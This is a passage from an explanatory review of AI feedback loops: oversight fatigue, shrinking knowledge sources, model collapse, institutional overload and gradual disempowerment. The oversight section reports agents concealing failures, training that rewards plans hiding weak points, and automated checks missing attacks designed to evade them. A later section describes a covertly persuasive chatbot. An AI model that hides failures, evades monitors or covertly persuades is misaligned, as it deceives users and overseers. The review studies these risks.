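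Mitchell and colleagues then add a feedback loop that runs through training. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. An alert reviewer might reject a weak plan that a tired one approves because it reads well. If developers count the tired reviewer's approval as a success, training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it, and such plans will make reviewers less careful still.

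This loop could have a tipping point. In an example with invented numbers, 90% of reviewers, tired or alert, approve a plan that admits its weak points, while 60% of alert reviewers and 98% of tired ones approve a plan that hides them. Training rewards honesty as long as fewer than about 79% of reviewers are tired, because the honest plan gets more approvals. Above that level, training rewards hiding weak points, and if the resulting plans lead even more reviewers to skim, the share keeps rising.

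The evidence becomes weaker towards the end of the argument:

| Step | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can check | 69% of developers agree that line-by-line review of agents' code can't keep up (Wu and colleagues) | Self-reports |
| People approve dangerous actions | Testers refused 13.6% of planted commands (Anthropic) | Experiment |
| Repetition makes people less careful | Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% within sessions; practitioners describe the same change | Comparison within an experiment, and self-reports |
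| Long use weakens the skills needed for oversight | Mixed results from medicine and aviation | Experiments and field studies, few of them on agents |
| Careless approvals make later models harder to oversee | No direct test | Inference |
| Agents learn which failures people will miss | Tests in which agents concealed failures | Experiments on concealment; the rest is inference |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, and its strength depends on how much weight developers give to users' approvals. They note that companies are shifting towards feedback from AI models, which they see as a further loss of human correction. This shift would also weaken the training loop, because careless approvals would have less influence on training.

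They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act. The usage data partly support the objection, since experienced users interrupt agents more. But interrupting an agent that has misunderstood a task is different from noticing a dangerous command, and nobody has shown that people get better at noticing dangerous commands with experience.

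### Older models of falling standards

System dynamicists studied organisations in which pressure for output gradually lowered standards long before AI agents existed. One common element in their models is a standard that follows past performance:

monthly change in standard = (recent performance − standard) / adjustment time

In an invented example, reviewers who normally spend 10 minutes on each request have only 6 minutes during a three-month rush. If the adjustment time is six months, the standard falls to 8.3 minutes. Managers who then plan staffing around 8.3 minutes never give reviewers enough time to return to 10, and a second, similar rush lowers the standard to 7.3. This balancing loop closes the gap by lowering the standard instead of improving the work.

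In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) modelled this process at a large British bank's consumer-lending centre. They estimated the model's parameters from the centre's records, interviews and direct observation. In the model, temporary staff shortages permanently lowered service standards. Calibration to real records makes this stronger evidence than a causal loop diagram, but all the records came from one workplace.

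A firm under pressure can fall into a related trap by cutting the time it spends on maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises immediately, and the damage appears later, when the firm has even less time to spare. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) gives one reason in its title. A reviewer who stops a dangerous command gets no credit either, because the only visible result is a delay. MIT Sloan's *What is a firefighting trap?* describes a similar cycle, in which staff invent undocumented workarounds when fixed procedures no longer suit the work. The workarounds accumulate until crises break out, which then take up managers' time.

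Rahmandad, in *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, compared two software products at an IT company with more than 16,000 employees. One stayed on schedule with high quality, while the other began well and then ran into delays and faults. The study drew on 70 interviews, 20 later interviews and a group session with 26 staff. In the resulting simulation, managers look for the best workload by trial and error. Adding features increases output at once, but customers report the bugs only after release, when managers have already committed the developers' time to new work. Rahmandad called this the "adaptation trap". The manager in the review-queue example falls into it by raising the number of actions before any missed faults surface. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, later used the trap to explain how two similar software organisations ended up with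 very different capabilities.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, and her colleagues applied system dynamics to NASA after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. NASA had built a strong safety programme after the fatal Apollo fire of 1967. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld found that the programme had kept its name while most of its important functions had disappeared or gone to contractors. Approval prompts that nobody reads are similar, since the control still exists on paper. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's safety culture to understand the accident and analyse the risks of a new independent technical authority. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes general patterns in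 the feedback loops that often precede accidents.

The NASA work is weaker as a test than as an explanation, because the modellers already knew the accident had happened. The project's *Phase1 Final Report* treats such models' ability to detect rising risk as a hypothesis.

Part of this work applies to AI agents. In all of these organisations, cutting corners brought a quick and visible benefit, while the harm came late and was hard to trace. The same is true of approving an agent's actions without reading them. The numbers don't apply, because standards at a bank may take months to slip, whereas Anthropic's testers became less careful within one session. The case studies also can't show how common erosion is, because the researchers chose organisations where something had gone wrong or performance had diverged. Finally, a bank adds capacity by hiring and training people, but a firm that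 uses agents can add automated checks almost immediately.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest answer to the volume loop is to ask people less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this by having users write rules in advance about what the agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. These users saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions than people who decided on every action as it came up. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, users approved 133 themselves. The comparison is imperfect because these users saw only the requests their own rules reserved for them. Even so, reducing the number of requests didn't make people refuse the excessive ones.

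Changing what people approve may work better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect such before-and-after comparisons are less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful developers do both. Users also seem to engage with plans, since they reject many of them, but an agent can depart from an approved plan.

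Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI, but leave evaluating these proposals to later research. Anthropic's experiment provides a rough estimate of how much breaks could help. If a break fully restored the testers' attention, they would refuse about 17% of dangerous commands late in a session instead of 5%, but would still approve about five out of six.

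Planted test errors address the trust loop by giving reviewers something to find even when the agent makes few mistakes, and they measure oversight directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they take effect, and recording how quickly reviewers approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. A firm needs many planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%; if they catch 50 out of 100, it could be from about 40% to 60%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

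Automated review has the largest measured effect. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so blocking every command that either rejected would have raised the share only to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In a separate test with Apollo Research, auto mode still missed 7% of the attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements.

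An automated check weakens the volume loop, but it can strengthen the other two. People who see few problems have less reason to look, and they get less practice at judging what an agent does. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A user who hasn't reviewed a command for weeks then has to make decisions just when the agent keeps attempting actions the check classifies as unsafe, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An employer can test whether its staff can do this by planting errors in those rare requests, where a miss would matter most.

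## Shrinking and recycled sources of information

A reviewer who doubts an agent's answer can look it up if someone has written a reliable page on the subject and keeps it up to date. AI could weaken such sources through two loops. In the first, people who get their answers from AI stop visiting public websites and contributing to them, which leaves less new human knowledge for readers and the companies that train AI. In the second, people keep writing, but AI shapes what they write, and later models learn from that writing. A question site would still face the first loop if it kept out every AI-written answer, and it could face the second even with a record number of contributors.

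### Fewer visits and contributions

The first loop has two versions that share most of their links:

questions put to AI → (−) visits to public sources → (+) new contributions → (−) questions put to AI

questions put to AI → (−) visits to public sources → (+) new contributions → (+) quality of AI answers → (+) questions put to AI

The upper version is reinforcing, because a site with fewer contributions is less useful, so more of its readers turn to AI. The lower version is balancing, because AI without fresh material gives worse answers, so people go back to other sources. AI companies can use old material for years, so the balancing version probably has the longer delay.

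Most studies measure the first two links, and many of them look at Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted answers before and after ChatGPT's release and found a drop of 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391. Such a count cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese question sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites.

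*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows how much such a comparison matters. It covers about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. In May 2024 Google began showing all American users AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the search results, but users in the European Union did not get them by default until 2025. After the change, average monthly visits from search engines to the English articles were 15.7% lower than before. Visits to the German articles also fell, by 10.8%, without AI Overviews. Dividing the share of English visits that remained by the share of German visits that remained (0.843/0.892) leaves a fall of about 5.5% to attribute to AI Overviews. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%.

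Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers account for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12% to 14%. The method removes any effect that chatbots had equally in all three languages, so it doesn't measure the total effect of AI. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits.

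Fewer visits to Wikipedia do not necessarily mean fewer contributions. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't. Among new and popular articles, those that resemble its output lost more views and edits than those that don't, though Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on edits as weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors for most languages. The number fell significantly in four language editions, but ChatGPT was unavailable in three of them, which points to other causes.

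A clear fall in contributions may mean little loss of knowledge if the missing ones would have repeated what others had already written. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to grade 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in widely discussed topics, which also lost share overall. The same analysis of 2019 to 2022 showed no similar shift, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation. Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists. But their figures are shares of all questions, so if the total fell by more than 72%, the site now receives fewer advanced questions too.

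The evidence on publishers is more about clicks than output. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites. They also cite a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews, perhaps because the Overviews often link to Reddit. Neither result shows whether publishers now produce less. There is even less research on open-source software projects. *Beyond Code* (2025), an early study of these projects, found no previous work on how generative AI affects the way their developers share knowledge.

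### A model of a shrinking knowledge commons

A knowledge commons is a stock of general knowledge that anyone can use. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how agents could drain one. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient. Studying the patient also adds a little to general knowledge, but other doctors get nearly all of that benefit, so it doesn't affect how hard the doctor works. An agent that supplies the specific knowledge gives the doctor less reason to study the patient.

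General knowledge also goes out of date. In the model, the stock measures how precisely the community knows something that keeps changing:

next stock = 1 / (drift + 1 / (stock + new contributions))

With a drift of 0.1, keeping the stock at 0.4 takes contributions of about 0.017 per period, and keeping it at 0.1 takes about 0.001. A small stock that shrinks to a quarter of its size therefore needs only about a sixteenth of the contributions to stay level.

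People contribute less as the stock shrinks, because specific knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poor. When a small stock shrinks to a quarter of its size, the reward for effort halves. Whether the stock recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Suppose contributions just covered the upkeep before the stock shrank. Sustaining the smaller stock then takes a sixteenth of the original effort, so the stock recovers only if the elasticity is below 4. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to an eighth and the stock recovers, but with an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32 and the stock keeps shrinking.

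Below that threshold, more accurate agents reduce the long-run stock of knowledge, but any community that starts with some knowledge keeps some. Above the threshold, the stock has a tipping point. Communities that start with less knowledge than this eventually lose it all, while those that start with more keep most of it. More accurate agents raise the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, communities lose all their knowledge however much they start with.

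An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% smaller reward would reduce effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, lists measuring this elasticity as future research. The result also depends on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. When they let AI generate some general knowledge, the collapse stops at a low level instead of zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's identical cohorts don't overlap, which leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

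Acemoglu and colleagues consider making agents' advice deliberately less precise so that people still have reasons to learn. Better sharing of human knowledge raises welfare and makes collapse less likely without making anyone's advice worse. But this protection grows slowly. In large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge adds the same fixed amount to how accurate AI can become before knowledge collapses.

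### Model collapse

The second loop concerns the data that models learn from. Model collapse is the loss of information, starting with rare information, when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Random sampling alone is enough to cause it. Suppose a collection of 100,000 words contains the word "isinglass" once. A crude language model copies the frequency of each word and writes a new collection of 100,000 words at random. The new collection contains "isinglass" once on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) that the word doesn't appear at all. If it doesn't, it can never return, because the next model learns only from the new collection.

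| Times the word appears at first | Chance it survives 1 generation | 5 generations | 12 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 36% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 96% | 77% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Fresh human text lets lost words return. If "isinglass" has vanished but 30% of each new collection comes from people who still use it at the old rate, the word has a 26% chance of coming back in each generation.

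*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested this on two kinds of language model. One was a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The other was OPT-125m, a small neural network trained on Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) that remained in the training text.

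| Human text in each new collection | Simple model, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Random sampling alone predicts the simple model's losses to within three percentage points. OPT-125m kept more rare words, probably because each generation started from the same pretrained network, which already contained them.

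Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of model collapse in 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that collapse doesn't occur when developers add synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing the human data. Le's simple model likewise lost no rare words when every past collection stayed in the training data. The popular reading that AI must get worse as its output fills the web therefore goes too far. However, Le also cites work in which even a small proportion of synthetic data causes collapse, and researchers still disagree about how to define collapse.

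Filtering synthetic text for quality can worsen the loss of rare words. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, only 5% of rare words survived, because text that looks typical contains few of them. When he kept a random half, 57% survived.

Old human data can't keep a model's knowledge current. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in a city, and had some of them move between generations of models. With 30% fresh text and 40% of the people moving each time, models that built on their predecessors gave an outdated city for 21% of them. Models trained only on fresh text did so for at most 3%. An archive largely solves the problem of losing rare knowledge, but it can't record a move that happened after it was made. Current knowledge still depends on people who go and find things out, which connects the two loops.

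### AI's influence on writing and decisions

Fresh human text helps most if AI hasn't already shaped it. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 question sites. By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. None of 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies rose by more than about 7%. Compared with such lists, the rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people edit answers least, and zero where they edit most.

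Liu couldn't observe who used AI. People may have pasted in its text, had it polish their own, or picked up its vocabulary from reading. Only the last means that AI has changed how people write unaided. Averages also hide large differences between communities, since some sites had no rise.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that the loop runs through human behaviour as well as text. People ask AI about symptoms, contracts and relationships and may act on its advice with little checking. Their decisions are then recorded as human behaviour, which later models learn from. The usual remedies for model collapse are to keep old data, filter out synthetic text and pay for new human data. These can keep AI-written text out of a training set, but they can't make the people who produce the new data independent of AI.

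Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that advice could become uniform. Suppose ten doctors each judge a hard case correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten follow one AI that is right 90% of the time, each doctor does better, but the chance that all are wrong rises to 10%. Controlled studies they cite show a similar trade-off in creative work, where AI can improve one person's output while making different people's work more alike.

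The more decisions people delegate, the more the loop amplifies a bias. In an invented example, people choose a fixed-rate mortgage half the time when they decide for themselves. Each new model recommends it 10 percentage points more often than people chose it in the latest data. The loop gain equals the share of decisions delegated, so fixed-rate mortgages settle at 52.5% of choices if people delegate 20% of these decisions, 60% if they delegate half, and 90% if they delegate 80%.

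Nobody knows that share for real decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, not whether people acted on AI's advice. They also say that the closed loop, in which more uniform human output trains the systems that made it uniform, "remains unstudied". The evidence therefore supports separate links in the loop but doesn't show that the whole loop amplifies anything.

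Retraining AI systems less often could improve what people learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that pools information. In the model, if the system updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting the paper models.

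### A field experiment on covert persuasion

A slight slant repeated in millions of conversations may not add up to a large change in opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 registered voters in the United States. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

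The covert chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fits that large effect, as it found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in arranged conversations.

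The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if the covert chatbot affected only the other 60%, it would have moved them by about 1.7 points, far below 21. The weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up over time.

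A modeller who took the 21 points as the effect of everyday use would therefore make this link many times too strong. Subtle slant can have a larger effect than the main covert result, though. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The delegation argument is about questions that people choose to ask, so this test may be the better guide.

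### Payments, checking and the return to human sources

Licensing payments could turn AI companies' use of public sources into income for those sources. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some programs that copy its pages in bulk. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the foundation also presented a strategy at its 2026 conference to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. Licensing payments can fund staff and servers, but Wikipedia's writers are volunteers, and the payments don't bring them more readers. Stack Overflow's 2024 partnership with OpenAI didn't stop the shift away from basic questions either. Links may help contributors more than payments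 do, if links are the reason Reddit gained commenters.

Provenance checks, which establish where a text came from, act on the second loop by helping developers keep AI-written text out of training data. They can't detect ideas that a person took from AI and reworded. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within five days of the chatbot's release because they were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. By May 2023, the company had told moderators across its network to stop relying on AI detectors.

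AI companies can also pay people to find out what is currently true. Le's results suggest that a modest share of fresh text preserves much of the information that would otherwise disappear, and paid researchers can concentrate on facts that have changed. But if the researchers ask AI instead of checking the facts themselves, the company pays for recycled answers.

The last balancing loop starts when people notice that AI has become less reliable. In another of Le's models, a right answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. Asking AI subtracts nothing, so it is the better choice as long as AI is right more than 70% of the time. More people then ask AI, fewer write down anything new, and AI's accuracy falls to 70%. If it drops lower, people go back to finding answers themselves. This keeps knowledge from collapsing, but on average people end up no better off than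 they were without AI.

That result assumes that everyone loses the same amount of payoff by finding out for themselves. If the loss varies from 0 to 0.6, the average payoff is 0.84, because people with larger losses gain from asking AI instead. The average rises to 0.93 if people can check AI's answer for a loss of 0.05 and look for themselves only when it is wrong. AI companies and regulators could therefore aim for answers that users can quickly compare with a source. Le hasn't tested these predictions on real users, who may not notice that an answer is out of date.

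Le's model and the knowledge-commons model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make different predictions about what people do as public knowledge declines. In Le's, AI gets worse and people start finding things out for themselves again, whereas in the knowledge-commons model, people's own effort becomes less worthwhile and they make even less of it. Data from Stack Overflow weakly support Le's prediction. Topics with little earlier material gained share after ChatGPT's release, and the share of questions tagged with OpenAI's own programming interface rose almost nineteenfold. More programmers were using that interface, so some increase was likely anyway. A better test would follow many subjects on which AI's answers have gone out of date and check whether people return to public forums to ask about them, and whether anyone there still answers.

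## Overload, adaptation and correction in institutions

Writing a grant application, a legal claim or a software bug report used to take hours, and many people gave up before they finished. Few institutions planned on this, but it kept submissions close to the number their staff could read. AI agents remove most of the work. An institution that receives too many submissions may then use AI to screen them, which could lead applicants to send even more:

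submissions → (+) automated screening → (−) chance that a person reads any one submission → (−) submissions

This loop is reinforcing only if worse odds make people submit more, for example by applying for fifty jobs instead of five. Queues have the opposite effect, since a long wait puts some people off:

submissions → (+) waiting time → (−) submissions

Long waits deter some people, which limits demand. Automated screening weakens this balancing loop by shortening the wait, just as widening a road removes the congestion that kept some drivers away.

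Suppose a foundation awards 50 grants of $20,000, and an application takes $500 worth of someone's time. If all applicants have the same chance of winning, applying is worthwhile as long as that chance is at least 2.5%, so up to 2,000 people apply. Agents then cut the cost of applying to $50, and the limit rises to 20,000. Applicants as a group gain nothing, because at either limit they spend $1 million worth of time and money to win $1 million in grants. But the foundation has ten times as many applications to read. Screening software would reduce the reading but not the number of applications. A $450 fee would bring the limit back to 2,000, but it would also exclude people who can't afford it.

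### Claims at an Australian tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission handles workplace disputes such as unfair dismissal. It received just over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 the following year, according to Dynamic Business. The Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 in the next ten months, a pace that would bring the full year to about 52,800. The Next Web's *AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years* mentions similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority.

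AI is clearly part of the reason. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) cites preliminary research by the Commission in which 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases used AI to prepare their claims. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), AI adds to the total by reducing the effort and stress that used to make people give up, and by giving them instructions and an assessment of their chances. It also steers people who can't claim unfair dismissal towards a "general protections" claim, which covers dismissal for a prohibited reason. Some of the new applicants presumably have good cases that they would once have abandoned.

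AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. In its *Update on GP dismissal reforms*, the Fair Work Commission expected general protections claims about dismissals to rise by 80% over three years. After such a rise, the additional claims would make up 44% of the total (80/180), about the same as the share of applicants who use AI. AI could therefore explain all of the growth only if almost none of these applicants would have applied without it. The largest yearly jump in total applications, about a third, also came in 2023–24, when fewer people used AI than now.

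The other explanations have problems too. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers whether the growth comes from the wider powers the government has given the Commission since 2022, but the Commission's president attributes it to the traditional types of case. A weak labour market would normally bring more dismissal claims, but according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, claims no longer clearly follow the labour market.

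The Commission has responded with a pilot scheme in which staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, explain the law and try to settle the dispute informally. In March 2026, *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note* (Hatcher, 2026) proposed that applicants state in their documents when they have used generative AI. Parliament also changed the law, so the Commission can now decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims (Rose, 2026, *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*).

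The Commission has adopted AI as well. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* records that in October 2026 the Commission disclosed using AI for the initial assessment of enterprise agreements, which are collective agreements on pay and conditions. The Commission does not use AI to screen the claims that are overloading it, and it rules out using generative AI to make decisions.

### Bug reports at curl

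curl, an open-source program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. During 2025, reports that looked plausible but turned out to be AI-written nonsense took up more and more of its developers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg then proposed to end the payments, telling heise online's *curl* that he hoped to slow the torrent "by removing the money incentive". The project did so at the start of February 2026.

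By April the junk had stopped, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. The project was therefore receiving more than four times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in 2024. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll, people from projects including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel described the same trend.

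Ending the payments probably helped stop the junk, though AI tools were also improving. Screening can't solve the new problem, because someone has to fix each real flaw, and attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. There are now too few people to make and check repairs.

Neither the Commission nor curl has reported letting AI reject submissions, so these cases don't test whether automated screening makes people submit more. curl's reporters adapted to its rules by hiding their use of AI. A better test would be to count how many applications each person sends before and after employers or funders introduce automated screening.

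### Institutions that need people less

The Commission and curl have more submissions than they can handle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about institutions that stop needing people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to function. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army, and so has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

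The economy and culture depend on people in a similar way. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so people both do most of the work and decide most of what it produces. Ideas also need people to spread them, and a belief that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI does the work, spreads the ideas and staffs the government, these systems could thrive while people do badly. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it.

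Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and can train a worker for $10,000. If the training adds $50,000 to the worker's lifetime wages, the government gets $15,000 back, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for it. If agents do most of the work and the training adds only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500. It will then pay for training only if voters insist or if it values education for other reasons.

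Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the predicted direction of AI's effect but doesn't show how large it would be. The effect could be stronger than in an oil state, which still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. It could also be weaker, because a democracy that automated its economy would start with working elections and courts, which many oil states never had.

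The connections between economy, state and culture could then form a reinforcing loop:

AI's share of work → (−) the state's need for citizens → (+) attention to citizens' interests → (−) support for replacing workers → (+) AI's share of work

This loop is separate from the consumer demand loop and could run even while the economy grew. Companies that profit from AI could strengthen it by lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

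Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. A state that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens would depend on the state for income while the state depended less on them. If the state regulated AI-made media to protect culture, it would gain power over what people hear. If voters gained more power over the state, AI that influenced their opinions would have more effect on policy.

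These arguments concern which links exist. The paper does not simulate the links or estimate a loop gain, but it suggests measurements that would help, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the companies and computers. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems were paid, competition from more copies could push their pay down, and governments could tax the rest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this ownership would not protect people who own nothing, and predicts that economic power would become concentrated in a small group rather than lost by everyone.

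The notes make a similar point about government. People who hold office would keep their legal powers, and it's hard to see why presidents and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose those powers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections and offices could survive but have less influence. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and AI-run policing could stop protests before they had any effect. Laws could also become too complex for people to use. A citizen's own AI might help by explaining the law and arguing the citizen's case, although a large company could afford a more capable one.

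Much therefore depends on whether AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their users want. The notes argue that truthful, aligned AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose control, and that those leaders are few enough to agree on a solution. Competition could still prevent a solution. Suppose one firm tells its AI to make the firm grow as fast as possible, and another insists that its managers stay in charge. If the faster-growing firm takes over the market, the cautious managers lose their influence too, even though both AI systems followed their instructions.

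*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten return with the catch, so fewer may turn back next time. How far this applies depends on how hard firms and states compete and whether they can enforce common rules. People who disagree about gradual disempowerment tend to disagree about both.

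The notes include a guess, with no derivation, that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats the likelihood as very uncertain. Both sides accept that a state could lose its reasons to serve ordinary citizens. They disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would lose power as well, which matters less to most of society than whether the state still has reasons to serve them.

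The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That time helps only if people notice the problem while they still have enough influence to correct it.

### Early decisions that bias later evidence

People can challenge a wrong decision only if they know about it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how mistakes could spread unseen between government agencies. In its hypothetical welfare system, agencies use AI agents to check claims and citizens use agents to make them. One agency's agent labels a claimant "high risk". Other agencies receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact. Because they use similar data and scoring methods, their own systems often reach the same conclusion, which then looks like independent confirmation.

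This is a constructed scenario, not a simulation. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that runs on interacting agents. They extrapolate from research on how software agents develop shared norms and from simpler automated systems, especially SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud, tax evasion and breaches of labour law. SyRI did not officially use ethnicity or gender, but it used details such as place of residence, which can stand in for them. The authorities also ran it only in poor neighbourhoods.

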